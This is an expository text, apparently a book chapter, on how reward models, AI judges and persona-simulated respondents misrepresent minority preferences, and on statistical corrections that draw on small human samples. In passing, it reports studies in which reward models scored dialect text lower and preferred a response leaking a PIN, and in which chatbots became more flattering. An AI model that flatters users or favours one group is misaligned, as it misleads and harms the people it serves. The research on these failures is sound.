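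In the training experiment, GPT-4o rather than human raters chose the response that better expressed each value, and it later judged the trained models. On a hand-labelled sample, it agreed with the labels 86 per cent of the time for one dimension and 78 per cent for the other. The experiment is good evidence that the candidate responses limit what a model can learn from any rater, human or AI. It doesn't show that people with traditional values would like the result. A traditional response written by a model may reflect an outsider's view of those values, and raters whose values are missing from the candidates will still have no suitable response to choose.

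The resulting dataset, Community Alignment, contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 human annotators in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For 2,582 requests, at least ten people judged the same responses, so researchers can see how their preferences differ.

### A judge that knows only the majority

Suppose a developer does offer two clearly different responses, A and B. In this invented example, 80 per cent of people prefer A with a probability of 0.9, and the other 20 per cent prefer it with a probability of 0.1. The probability that a randomly chosen person picks A is

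0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model that fits these choices will score A above B by ln(0.74/0.26), or about 1.05. If an AI judge has learned only what the majority likes and gives A a probability of 0.9, the gap grows to ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.20.

The usual accuracy check would not reveal that a judge ignores the minority's preference. If 74 per cent of people prefer response A, a judge that always picks A agrees with a random person 74 per cent of the time. Two random people agree only 62 per cent of the time (0.74² + 0.26²), so the judge looks more reliable than a human rater.

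Training then widens the difference. In the idealised calculation used for the delivery company's assistant, with β at 0.5 and two responses that start out equally likely, a model gives response B 11 per cent of the time if it is trained on the human choices and about 1 per cent if it is trained on the judge's.

Human labels don't protect the minority either. People picked B 26 per cent of the time, but the model trained on their choices produces B less than half as often. With β at 0.1, B practically disappears whoever supplies the labels. The pooled figure of 0.74 would also be the same if everybody mildly preferred A, so a reward model trained only on the pooled choices cannot distinguish a population that mostly doesn't mind from one in which a fifth of the people consistently don't get the answer they prefer.

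### Whose opinions reward models share

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) looks for such leanings in seven open reward models. Each model scored every possible answer to 493 questions from Pew surveys. Yang converted the scores into percentages, which can be compared, much like poll results, with the answers of 60 groups of Americans.

The reward models differed widely in how well they matched people overall, but they tended to rank the groups in the same order. The average rank correlation between two models was 0.67, and it was higher for groups defined by income (0.91) or political party (0.83). The models best matched people from the American South with less formal education. They matched some religious groups and people with more extreme political views less well.

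The shared ranking matters because training depends on which responses score higher, so switching to another reward model may not help a group that all the models rank low. But the ranking doesn't show how large the differences are, and it may partly result from the method of comparison. If a reward model's scores are close together, converting them to percentages gives every answer a similar share, which will resemble the answers of any evenly divided group. The models also scored survey answers, which are very different from the responses they were trained to compare.

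### African American Language

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. Speakers may leave out "is", for example, where other varieties require it. The researchers took 1,843 comparisons from a standard test of reward models and used a set of rules to translate the requests and responses into African American Language. They then checked whether 17 reward models still gave the higher score to the response that the test marks as better.

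All 17 reward models did worse on the translated text, by 4 percentage points on average and by as much as 7. The difference was statistically significant for 12. Some of the errors were serious. For the question "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one model correctly preferred a refusal. When the question became "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it preferred a response that gave out a number.

All the models also scored responses translated into African American Language lower than the originals, even when the request was in African American Language. A model trained on such scores would learn to answer in mainstream English, whichever variety the user writes in.

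The translations are synthetic, which weakens the result. Speakers of African American Language who checked the translation rules found that they preserved meaning well, but rated the naturalness of the text at only 3 out of 5. A reward model may give awkward writing a lower score in any variety. When Mire and colleagues used pairs of texts written by people, six reward models scored the mainstream version higher, nine scored the African American Language version higher, and two showed no significant difference. Those texts are also a poor test, because they came mostly from social media and were not responses to a request. The experiment still needs comparisons that speakers have written and judged themselves.

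It is also unclear whether a chatbot should reply in African American Language to people who write in it. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language considered a chatbot less trustworthy when it used that variety than when it used standard English. Some users may prefer replies in mainstream English, but a reward model's lower scores for their variety aren't based on asking them.

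### Biases that cancel

An average can hide biases that run in opposite directions. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, used a test in which a sentence introduces someone and the reward model scores two ways of continuing. After a sentence about a man from the Middle East, for instance, one continuation calls him a pacifist and the other says he is probably a terrorist. The results for Skywork-8B, a popular reward model, look like this when converted to percentages:

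| Kind of stereotype | Pairs | Preferred the stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 976 | 43% |
| Profession | 827 | 58% |
| Gender | 242 | 64% |
| Religion | 78 | 40% |
| All | 2,123 | 51% |

Skywork-8B tends to avoid racial stereotypes and to prefer those about gender and profession, although its overall figure suggests no leaning. With only 78 pairs, the figure for religion could easily be due to chance. Of the 16 models in the study built specifically as reward models, 12 significantly preferred gender stereotypes and none significantly preferred the opposite.

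Even a separate figure for gender can mislead. The reward model ArmoRM-8B scored gender stereotypes higher in 67 per cent of pairs on the first test, the most of the five models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez examined closely. On a second test, which changes only the pronoun in a sentence about someone's job, it scored the female version higher 51 per cent of the time. A model can score "he" and "she" equally on average and still score a caring woman higher than a caring man.

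InternLM2-7B seemed to do best at avoiding stereotypes, but it also preferred an irrelevant sentence to a relevant, stereotyped one in 56 per cent of pairs, a flaw in a model meant to grade answers. When given an explicit instruction to continue the text, it behaved like the other models on both measures. Each of these figures therefore depends on the prompt as well as the reward model.

### Telling the judge whom to represent

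If a judge favours some people's preferences by default, a developer could try to correct this with persona prompts. In the example of responses A and B, the developer could prompt the judge to answer once as a member of each group, then weight the two answers by the groups' sizes. This would recover the correct figure of 0.74 only if the judge answered as the groups do.

In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested 23 open-weight models as judges. They used 43,402 ratings in which 971 people scored how polite, intimate or offensive a text was on a five-point scale. The models rated the same texts, first with no persona and then as a person with a stated gender, age, race or education, or a combination of two of these.

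The researchers compared whole distributions of ratings as well as averages. Four men and four women had rated how offensive they found a Reddit comment attacking politicians who tell women what to do with their bodies. The men all chose the second or third point on the scale. Two of the women found the comment not offensive at all, one chose the middle, and one found it very offensive, which gave the women the same average as the men. When Llama 70B answered as a woman, it gave "not offensive at all" a probability of 84 per cent and "very offensive" almost no probability, so it would rarely reproduce the rating of the woman who objected most.

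Without a persona, most of the judges were closer to White annotators than to Black or Asian ones, and all were closest to people with a college degree. Adding a persona made almost no difference on average to the instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests and are the kind people normally use. Five of the twelve improved, five got worse and two stayed the same.

Within that average, the persona moved these judges' ratings closer to those of White annotators and men, and further from those of Black and Asian annotators and women. The shift away was largest for offensiveness. When a judge answered as a Black person, its offensiveness ratings were about 0.3 points further from those of Black annotators than with no persona. For Black women, the difference was about 0.35 points.

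Giving the judges a persona often shifted their ratings in ways that did not reflect the group's own ratings. Black annotators rated comments 0.21 points more offensive than average, but the Black persona raised the judges' ratings by 0.32. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, but answering as a woman raised the judges' ratings by 0.16. Asian annotators found emails slightly less polite than other annotators did, but the Asian persona made the judges rate them as more polite. Larger models matched people's ratings better overall but gained no more from personas than smaller ones did.

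Each text had only about six ratings in all, so these distributions come from small numbers. The largest model had 70 billion parameters, and a more capable judge might do better. But a developer who checked only the average effect would conclude that personas are harmless, even though they did the most harm to the groups that developers most often use personas to include.

A persona prompt can't help much if people's backgrounds hardly affect their ratings. Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* that backgrounds have little effect on whether people judge a tweet to be sexist. They attribute 92 per cent of the variation in labels to the tweets and about 8 per cent to demographics and error, but their own estimates don't support that division. They put the variance at 33.72 for tweets, 5.54 for individual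 annotators and 0.30 for language, and a model of this kind normally adds a fixed 3.29 for random noise. Tweets then account for 79 per cent of the variation, individual annotators for 13 and noise for 8. This calculation doesn't include demographic effects, so their share is unknown.

Mohammadi and colleagues also gave personas to four models, in English and Spanish. Accuracy fell in six of the eight comparisons, stayed the same in one and rose in one. Most of the changes were a point or two. But the researchers scored the models against the majority's label for each tweet, so a persona that reproduced a dissenting group's labels would have scored lower. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the personas resembled real people.

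Reward models respond even less to such prompts. Yang tried three ways of describing a group before each question, and the reward models usually matched the group better without any description.

A judge may need to know more about a person than a few demographic facts. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 of the PRISM participants back after two years to compare four chatbots without knowing which was which. They also had GPT-4o play each participant, using that person's demographics and written account of their values and what they wanted from AI. Across all participants, the simulated rankings nearly matched the chatbots' actual popularity, although one version swapped the top two. The simulations were much less accurate for individuals. GPT-4o identified a participant's favourite 40 per cent of the time after reading that participant's actual conversations and 32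 per cent of the time after holding its own conversations, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69 per cent of the time.

### Preferences of invented people

Some developers use personas to build whole preference datasets. *PERSONA* (2024) starts from individual records in a US Census Bureau survey, which preserve realistic combinations of age, race, work and income. GPT-4 then fills in the rest of each character, and the personas supply preferences between responses. *Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (2024), which uses the data, reports 1,000 personas with 200 preference pairs each.

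One of the personas is an extremely agreeable one-year-old boy from Missouri who "loves to play with his food". A population that follows the census should include infants, but a one-year-old has no opinion about which of two chatbot responses is better, so a language model must have made up all of his. The adult personas' opinions were made up the same way, which is easier to forget because they are more plausible.

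The dataset is still useful as a testbed, which is what its makers call it. A researcher testing whether a training method can learn conflicting preferences needs data that contain such preferences, whether or not real people hold them. But training a chatbot on the same data and advertising it as reflecting the American public would pass off simulated preferences as real ones, unless someone had first compared the personas' choices with those of real Americans.

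*PLURAL* (2026) uses language models to turn real people's answers to a values survey into preferences between chatbot responses. To test whether the survey was necessary, *PLURAL* also builds a comparison dataset for India from a large public collection of invented personas, keeping the roughly 1,300 that contained the word "india". The survey-based data worked better for teaching a model Indian values, though part of the full version's advantage came from its much larger size. Even in the survey-based data, real people answered only the survey, and a model decided what their answers implied about chatbot responses.

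### Inherited and added bias

A reward model's bias can come from human raters, an AI judge, the candidate responses, the underlying language model, or chance events in training. To tell these sources apart, researchers need either the same comparisons labeled by both people and an AI judge, or two reward models that differ only in who supplied the labels. The studies by Yang, by Mire and colleagues, and by Ghazaryan and Dönmez examined finished reward models, so they can reveal a bias but not its source.

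In the pronoun test, Skywork-8B chose the male version 73 per cent of the time. INF-ORM-70B, whose makers trained it on data derived from Skywork's, had no clear preference, and two other models preferred the female version. Ghazaryan and Dönmez conclude that this bias probably depends more on the individual training run than on the preference data, though the models also differ in size and design. Mire and colleagues suspect the data in their case, because they found little African American Language in the datasets used to train reward models.

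Occhipinti and colleagues compared each judge with the people it was supposed to represent, so any gap between the two is an error that the substitution adds. They also tested eleven models before and after instruction tuning. Before tuning, personas brought the judges closer to every racial group and to both sexes. After tuning, personas brought them closer to some groups but further from others. This suggests that instruction tuning caused the change. But developers often use human preferences in that tuning, so a bias that the judge adds may have come from earlier raters.

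*PRISM-X* separates the two kinds of bias most directly, because people and their simulated counterparts did the same task. Both favoured longer conversations and flattering, overly agreeable responses to about the same degree, so replacing the people would not have removed these preferences. Chatbots trained on the real participants' earlier choices had already become more flattering. The simulated users were also much more likely than the people to choose a chatbot because of its position on the screen.

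In these studies, nobody both trained matching reward models on human and AI labels and compared the results across groups of people. Google trained such models in its experiment with human and AI feedback but did not report results by group.

Such an experiment would also need better human labels than developers usually have. Zhang and colleagues count 169,352 comparisons from 115 people, or nearly 1,500 each, in Anthropic's widely used dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, so a judge that reproduced the dataset perfectly would reproduce the preferences of only those people. PRISM has far more raters, but they all speak English, work through one online platform, and are more often White, Western and educated than the world's population.

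## Correcting stand-ins with a small human sample

A company can justify using simulated customers in two ways. It can show that their answers matched those of real people on earlier questions, then rely on their answers to a new one. Or it can also ask a small sample of real people the new question, and use their answers to correct the simulated ones. Simile's figure of 85 to 99 per cent accuracy is evidence of the first kind.

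### Trusting a model because it was right before

Jessica Hullman (2025), in *Validating language models as study participants*, describes a "validate-then-simulate" approach. Researchers show that a model's answers correlate with people's in a few published studies, then imply that it will do as well in related ones. Hullman doesn't object to this for exploratory work, such as finding badly worded questions, but doesn't think it can support conclusions about people.

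One problem is that the model may have been trained on the earlier results, as it probably was with Donald Trump's approval rating. The other problem is that a model's errors can be small on average and still be related to whatever the researcher is studying. Suppose 40 per cent of older people and 46 per cent of younger people want a product, and a model overstates the first figure by 5 points and understates the second by 5. If the two groups are the same size, the model's overall figure is exactly right, but its results wrongly suggest that older people are more likely to want the product.

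A more careful kind of validation uses the model's past errors to set a margin of uncertainty. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) gives an example in which 40 per cent of people would say yes to a question and a model says yes 60 per cent of the time. The confidence interval is too wide to be useful with six or fewer synthetic answers, but with 18 or more it is so narrow that it excludes the true 40 per cent.

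Huang and colleagues therefore limit the number of synthetic answers. They take questions that people have already answered, compute an interval from the first k synthetic answers to each, and count how often the interval misses the human result. For a 95 per cent interval, they choose the largest k at which it misses on at most 2.5 per cent of the questions, provided every smaller k also meets that limit. The limit is strict to allow for chance error in the human results.

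For yes-or-no questions, k is also roughly the number of people whose answers would be as informative as the model's. If k is 30, a million generated answers are only about as informative as answers from 30 people. In tests on social opinions and school exam questions, k varied substantially between models and subjects. But the guarantee holds only on average, over new questions that resemble the old ones, so a company can't tell whether its question is an exception.

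### The rectified estimate

Rectification avoids this problem by using real answers to the present question. Let y be a person's answer, and let f be the answer a model gives when prompted with that person's characteristics. A pollster has f for a large number of people, N, and both y and f for a separate random sample of n people. The rectified estimate is

(mean of f over the N people) + (mean of y − f over the n people).

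The first term is wrong by the model's average error, which the second term estimates and removes. On average, the two means of f cancel and leave the mean of y, however inaccurate the model is. This is the basic form of prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023.

In the invented bus layout example, 40 per cent of wheelchair users favoured the layout, but 62 or 81 per cent of the personas did, depending on the wording. Suppose the manufacturer now asks 100 randomly chosen wheelchair users and generates a persona to match each one. Of the 100 users, 41 say yes.

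| | "Makes boarding quicker" | "Lets you travel more independently" |
|---|---|---|
| All personas | 62% | 81% |
| The 100 matched personas | 60% | 82% |
| The 100 people | 41% | 41% |
| Correction | −19 points | −41 points |
| Rectified estimate | 43% | 40% |

Changing the wording given to the personas moved the raw figure by 19 points and the rectified one by only 3. The manufacturer could publish either rectified figure without presenting its assumptions as findings, because real people's answers could overturn those assumptions.

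The two means of f cancel only if both sets of personas describe the same population. A manufacturer that invents 1,000 wheelchair users and compares them with 100 real ones may be correcting the answers of one kind of person with the error measured for another. Kulynych and colleagues point out that most of these methods suit partly synthetic data, in which the people are real and only some of their answers are missing. Research on wholly synthetic records has barely begun. The methods also work for only a limited range of statistics, such as averages, quantiles and some regressions.

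Pooling synthetic answers with real ones cannot replace this correction. If the manufacturer pooled its 100 people with 1,000 personas under the second wording, it would report 77 per cent support, with an apparent standard error of 1.3 points. Kulynych and colleagues warn that standard methods give invalid confidence intervals for such pooled data. Unlike a developer, who can test a classifier on new patients, a researcher estimating an unknown average has no test set that would reveal the mistake.

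Kulynych and colleagues are especially worried about clinical trials. Some researchers propose adding synthetic patients to trials that recruited too few real ones, and have tested the idea on trials whose results they already knew. Nobody could run that check on a trial that really had too few patients, because its full results would be unknown. Kulynych and colleagues prefer the approach of Poulet and colleagues, who predicted patients' outcomes with a model and used real outcomes to correct the predictions. This increased the trial's statistical power without biasing its result.

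### How much the synthetic answers add

The manufacturer could also have reported the 41 per cent from its 100 real respondents, which is unbiased without any correction. Synthetic answers are worth including only if they reduce the effect of chance. The variance of the rectified estimate is

Var(f)/N + Var(y − f)/n,

compared with Var(y)/n for the people alone. Synthetic answers are cheap, so N can be large enough to make the first term negligible. The rectified estimate is then better only if the differences between people and their stand-ins vary less than people's answers do.

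A simulation with exactly the right average can fail this test. Suppose 40 per cent of people and 40 per cent of personas say yes, but only 60 per cent of personas give the same answer as the person they represent. The variance of the differences between paired answers is 0.40, while the variance of people's answers is 0.24. A hundred people plus unlimited personas would then give an estimate about as precise as 60 people alone would.

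The pollster can avoid the loss by replacing f with λf in both terms, where λ is a weight. A weight of 0 ignores the model and a weight of 1 gives the original formula. With unlimited synthetic answers, the best weight is the covariance of y and f divided by the variance of f, and it reduces the variance of the estimate to

Var(y)(1 − ρ²)/n,

where ρ is the correlation between people's answers and those of their matched stand-ins. The effective sample size, the number of people who would give the same precision on their own, is therefore n/(1 − ρ²).

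| Correlation ρ | What 100 people are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.17 (the example above) | 103 |
| 0.35 | 114 |
| 0.50 | 133 |
| 0.71 | about 200 |
| 0.90 | 526 |

A stand-in is useful when it tracks the differences between individuals, so a model that gives every person the correct average answer would add nothing. A model that rates everything two points too high for everyone would be ideal, because the correction removes a constant error completely.

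Even a correlation of 0.35 would modestly reduce the standard error of the manufacturer's estimate, from 4.9 points to 4.6. If each interview cost $30, unlimited synthetic answers would save $420 for every 100 people interviewed.

Hullman reports that synthetic answers have so far increased effective sample size by at most about 15 per cent, even when they far outnumber human ones. Better models may not increase this gain much, because people's behaviour in surveys and experiments is partly random and no model can predict the random part. Hullman expects larger gains when models label text, because researchers have usually worked to make their human labellers agree.

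### Results with real surveys

Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tried rectification on three questions from American surveys. The questions covered how many calories people ate in a day, whether they lived better than their parents had at the same age, and how well Supreme Court justices kept politics out of their decisions. The researchers simulated the answers in four ways and corrected each simulation with 100 real answers, using the best weight. These are averages over the three questions, with error as a percentage of the true value:

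| Simulation | Error before correction | Error after correction | Gain in effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with demographic facts | 56% | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Persona written from earlier answers | 51% | 5.4% | 6.9% |
| Model fine-tuned on the same survey | 35% | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| Model fine-tuned on other survey data | 86% | 3.5% | 1.3% |

Krsteski and colleagues summarise the error as 24 to 86 per cent before correction and below 5 per cent after. But the 24 per cent comes from a baseline that used people's answers from the previous day or random answers, with no language model. One of the four methods also stayed slightly above 5 per cent.

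Most of the improvement came from the 100 people's answers. The average answer to the question about living standards was 3.16 on a six-point scale. If the standard deviation was about 1.2, the average of 100 people would typically miss the true value by 3 per cent without any simulation. The best weights for the simulated answers were also low, averaging between 0.05 and 0.3 depending on the question, so the corrected estimates were mostly the human average.

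The gain in effective sample size is a fairer measure of what the simulation contributed. The largest gain was 14 per cent, for personas on the calorie question, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. Gains shrank as the number of real answers rose from 50 to 200. When Krsteski and colleagues gave the synthetic answers full weight, the estimates from 100 people were only as precise as those from 57 to 68 people without synthetic data.

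A company with some real answers could use them to fine-tune the model instead of correcting its results. It can't use the same answers for both, because a model does unusually well on answers it has already learned, which would make its error look too small. Krsteski and colleagues divided 1,000 answers about calories between the two uses, and the error was lowest when they used 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for correction. Using more for fine-tuning could increase precision, but the error rose and the results became less predictable.

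Fine-tuning does have one advantage over rectification, which corrects an average but leaves every simulated person's answer unchanged. Krsteski and colleagues recommend using all the real answers for fine-tuning if a company wants to ask its simulated customers follow-up questions.

### Which questions to ask real people

A model may be useful for only some of a survey's questions. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) gives the example of a firm that wants to know whether people would pay $4 more for an oat-milk latte and whether the government should ban gas stoves. The model might predict individuals' answers about the latte fairly well but predict the same answer about stoves for nearly everyone. The firm should then ask more real people about stoves.

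They define a question's rectification difficulty, A, as the variance that remains after the best use of the synthetic answers. For an average, this is Var(y)(1 − ρ²). If all questions matter equally and cost the same to ask, the total error is smallest when the number of respondents for each question is proportional to √A. Suppose A is 1 for the latte and 4 for the stoves, and the firm can afford 1,000 answers. It should collect about 333 on the latte and 667 on the stoves, which makes the combined variance 10 per cent lower than collecting 500 on each.

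The firm doesn't know A before it runs the survey, so Ye and Yoganarasimhan train a second model to predict it from a new question's wording, using old questions that both people and a language model have answered. This is a safer way to rely on past questions than validate-then-simulate. If the prediction is wrong, the firm sends some respondents to the wrong questions, but their answers still remove the bias.

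They tested the method on behavioural-economics questions and a large political survey from 2024. It reduced the mean squared error by 11.4 per cent on the economics questions and 10.5 per cent on the political ones, compared with putting every question to the same number of people and using no synthetic answers. Rectification without reallocation reduced the error by only 3.6 and 1.5 per cent. The best weight for the synthetic answers was zero for 26 of the 68 economics questions and 40 of the 133 political ones.

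Part of the benefit may not require a language model. Rectification difficulty also depends on how much people's answers vary, and pollsters have known since Jerzy Neyman's 1934 work to collect more responses where answers vary more.

### When one correction doesn't fit everyone

In another invented example, a city asks whether residents oppose closing the staffed ticket offices at its stations. It simulates the whole population and corrects the result with a random sample of 1,000 people, 30 of whom are blind. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the sample matches the population exactly.

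| Opposed to closing the offices | Blind residents (30) | Other residents (970) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic answers | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Real answers | 80% | 50% | 50.9% |
| Synthetic answers after one overall correction | 50.9% | 50.9% | 50.9% |

The correction makes the overall figure exactly right. But if the city applies the same correction to each group, its figure for blind residents goes from 20 points too low to 29 points too low, because the correction mostly reflects the model's error about everyone else. The city could not detect this from the overall figure. Even if the sample had included no blind people, the overall estimate would have been 50 per cent, which is off by less than one point in a survey with a margin of error of about three.

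The city could correct the figure for blind residents using only the 30 blind people in the sample. That would remove the bias, but the estimate of 80 per cent would have a margin of error of plus or minus 14 points. If the synthetic answers had a correlation of 0.35 with the real ones, using them would make the estimate as precise as one from 34 blind people without the model, and reduce the margin to 13 points. For a margin of 5 points, the city would need about 245 blind respondents without the model or 215 with it. As in fairness augmentation, the city would still have to find members of the group, and here it would have to recruit them specifically.

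Krsteski and colleagues saw a milder version of this in the calorie data. They corrected a fine-tuned model with a single adjustment for everyone and then examined seven overlapping groups. The error fell for six of them (for men, from 13.9 to 8.7 per cent) but rose for women, from 4.6 to 7.3 per cent. The smallest group had 717 members, so the results provide little evidence about groups as small as the city's blind residents. Krsteski and colleagues warn that correction can pull estimates towards the majority and leave minorities' answers wrong.

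### Correcting AI preference labels

Researchers have begun to apply the same idea to preference data. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) uses it to rank language models, combining many cheap verdicts from an AI judge with fewer human ones. Training is harder to correct because it produces a whole model instead of a single number.

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, correct the training loss. People and the AI judge both label a small set of comparisons, and the judge alone labels a much larger set. The corrected loss is

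(loss on the large set, AI labels) − (loss on the small set, AI labels − loss on the small set, human labels).

If the judge favours padding, it will rate padded responses in the small set higher than people do, and the subtraction removes the difference. When the two sets contain different kinds of responses, Xia and colleagues also reweight the small set to resemble the large one.

In one test, researchers took human comparisons of summaries, reversed 40 per cent of the labels at random to imitate an AI judge, and then restored the human labels for a fifth of the comparisons. GPT-4o mini preferred the corrected model's summaries to reference summaries 79 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for a model trained on the uncorrected mixture and 80 per cent for one trained entirely on human labels.

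That nearly closes the gap, but the errors in this test were random reversals, which average out, while a judge's consistent bias toward padded answers does not. Xia and colleagues also didn't train a model on only the fifth of the data with human labels, so the test can't show whether adding the AI labels helped. In a more realistic test, a small language model supplied the biased labels, but a larger language model supplied the labels that were meant to represent people's.

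*ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with human labels alone. It also proves that unbiased corrections of this type have the same limit in training as in surveys. However many AI labels are added, the variance of each training step can't fall below a minimum set by the number of human labels and by how closely the AI labels' effect on the model tracks the human labels' effect. The paper's own method gets below this minimum by accepting some of the AI's bias, and it accepts less when the bias is large.

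They gave a reward model human labels for 5 per cent of its training comparisons and labels from another AI model for the rest. These are the shares of new comparisons it then judged correctly:

| How often the AI labels agreed with people | Human labels alone | Uncorrected mixture | Unbiased correction | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
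| 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

In the last row, the AI agrees with people half the time on a choice between two responses, which is no better than chance, yet its labels apparently improved the result by five points. Some of ABC-Align's advantage must therefore come from something other than information about people's preferences, perhaps from steadier training.

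Another of their experiments treats the UltraFeedback dataset as the human standard, but an AI generated UltraFeedback's judgments, according to Liu and colleagues' survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover one AI's preferences from a noisy copy of them. *DeDPO* (2026) reports that image generators trained with corrected synthetic labels matched or outperformed those trained entirely on human labels.

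Even a perfectly corrected judge would match only people's pooled preferences. Training a model on those preferences can still almost eliminate the response a minority prefers, as in the example of responses A and B. To serve that minority, a developer would need enough labels from its members to correct the judge for them separately, and a model that can give different people different answers.

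## Consent and control for the people represented

Making a simulation more accurate does not give the people it represents control over how their data is used or what is decided with it. A city could survey enough blind residents to correct its simulation of them and accurately estimate how many oppose closing the ticket offices. Most blind residents might still not know that the simulation exists, so they could not object to the city's use of their records or withdraw their data. The city could also close the offices despite their opposition.

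### Consent as grounds for deleting a model

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so much of the enforcement of privacy falls to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices "unfair or deceptive" business practices. If a company collects people's data without proper consent, the FTC can treat this as deception without proving that the company meant to deceive. In settlements, it has made companies delete the data and any models they trained on it. Whitney and Norman cite cases against the photo app Everalbum, WeightWatchers' Kurbo, Amazon's Ring and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. They argue that having to delete a model deters companies far more than a modest fine, because the model may be a company's most valuable asset.

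One concern is that synthetic data can remove or hide the grounds for an FTC order to delete models. If a designer builds faces in software by choosing the bone structure, skin and hair, there may be nobody whose consent the company needed. If a generator learned from real photographs, the company did need consent, but after several rounds of copying and altering it may be impossible to tell whose photographs the generator learned from. The FTC relies on a company's own records to work out which models to delete, and has few ways to verify that the company has deleted them.

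Rite Aid trained a biased face recognition system on footage from its shops without the consent of the people filmed, and the system wrongly picked out people in certain protected groups as likely criminals. Whitney and Norman point out that if Rite Aid had used synthetic faces instead, the FTC could have relied only on its power over unfair practices. It would have had to show a substantial injury that people could not reasonably avoid and that the benefits did not outweigh. The FTC did bring an unfairness case against Rite Aid, but the company had skipped even basic risk assessments and broken an earlier settlement. A more careful company might be harder to pursue, and because these cases ended in settlements, no court has defined the limits of the FTC's power.

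The argument is most convincing when the real source is hidden. A company that obtains photographs by deception, trains a generator on them and then trains a recognition system on the generator's output has still profited from the deception. An order to delete everything derived from the photographs could in principle cover both the generator and the recognition system. Proving the connection to the photographs is difficult, so a duty to record where data came from would help.

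If a dataset was made without anyone's data, nobody's consent has been violated. Shoppers then lose an indirect protection, since the FTC would have been acting on how Rite Aid obtained its footage, not on how it treated the people it misidentified. Rules about the harm itself would protect them better. But few synthetic faces are entirely invented. Software like the face generator described earlier often starts from scans of real people, and Whitney and Norman call those people's consent ambiguous at best.

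### Sparing people exposure

Some people would rather not be in a dataset. Whitney and Norman acknowledge that collecting data about marginalised groups, even to provide services to them, often makes them more visible in ways that hurt them. They also cite evidence that face recognition works better on people whose faces are in the training data. Someone with reason to fear being recognised may prefer that the developer use an invented face.

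*Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* (Strandburg, Cofone and Tilmes, 2025) accepts that synthetic data carries less privacy risk overall than identifiable records. Synthetic data also often fits the principle of data minimisation, under which organisations should use no more personal data than they need. But small groups get the least protection. When a generator has only a few real members of a group to learn from, a synthetic record may resemble one of them closely enough to identify that person. Adding noise reduces this risk but tends to reduce accuracy most for the same groups.

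Synthetic data may even leave people with less legal protection, because most privacy laws cover only data about identifiable people. Strandburg and colleagues imagine a company that makes synthetic data from records of its users' sexual orientations. The synthetic records don't have to match real users, but they keep the statistical patterns, which the company could use to infer who else is gay, including people whose data it never collected. They conclude that legal rules should depend on the risks a dataset creates for individuals and groups, instead of whether it is real or anonymous.

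Synthetic data seems limited in how much it can do for privacy. It spares people from supplying records to train a model, but the people the model is later used on still have to provide their own data. A job applicant still has to submit a real CV to a hiring system trained entirely on invented ones.

### What EU law asks developers to try first

A developer who wants to know whether a hiring system is unfair to religious minorities may need to know applicants' religion. EU law treats religion, race, health and sexual orientation as special categories of personal data, which organisations may process only in limited circumstances. Article 10(5) of the AI Act, passed in 2024, allowed providers of high-risk AI systems to use such data to detect and correct bias, but only if they could not do this effectively with other data, including synthetic data.

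The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) has since deleted Article 10(5) and put a broader version in a new Article 4a. The changes entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. In January, the EU's data protection bodies had recommended that such processing still be allowed only when "strictly necessary", the National Law Review reported. The final agreement reinstated that standard, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

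A developer may still use sensitive data only if the work on bias "cannot be effectively fulfilled by processing other data, including synthetic or anonymised data". The developer must also record why other data would not work, restrict access to the sensitive data, keep it from other parties, and delete it once the bias has been corrected or the retention period ends. Article 4a now gives the same permission to providers of other AI systems and to organisations that use AI systems, but doesn't oblige them to look for bias.

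All of these duties apply to real sensitive data, so a hurried team has a reason to generate synthetic records for a minority, balance the numbers and stop there, even if its generator represents that minority poorly. A more careful team faces a circular problem, because the best evidence that synthetic data is inadequate is a comparison with real members' data, which the team needs a legal justification to process. It could cite published tests, or ask some members for explicit consent, which EU data protection law generally accepts as a separate justification.

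The rule's effect depends on how "effectively" is interpreted. If synthetic data only has to produce a balanced dataset, the rule encourages diversity-washing. If it has to reduce bias against real people, developers will often need a few hundred sensitive records to check the system, even when synthetic records are good enough to train it. The second reading fits the law's purpose better, because the European Union justifies the exception as a way to protect people from discrimination. The duty to delete the data also protects people, but a developer may then need to collect new records to test the next version of the system.

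### Letting the public write the principles

The researchers who developed Constitutional AI thought that a wider group should eventually rewrite its principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to do this by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project. They recruited 1,002 American adults to represent the population by age, gender, income and region. The survey company could not track race. The researchers also screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because an earlier trial without this screening had produced poor data.

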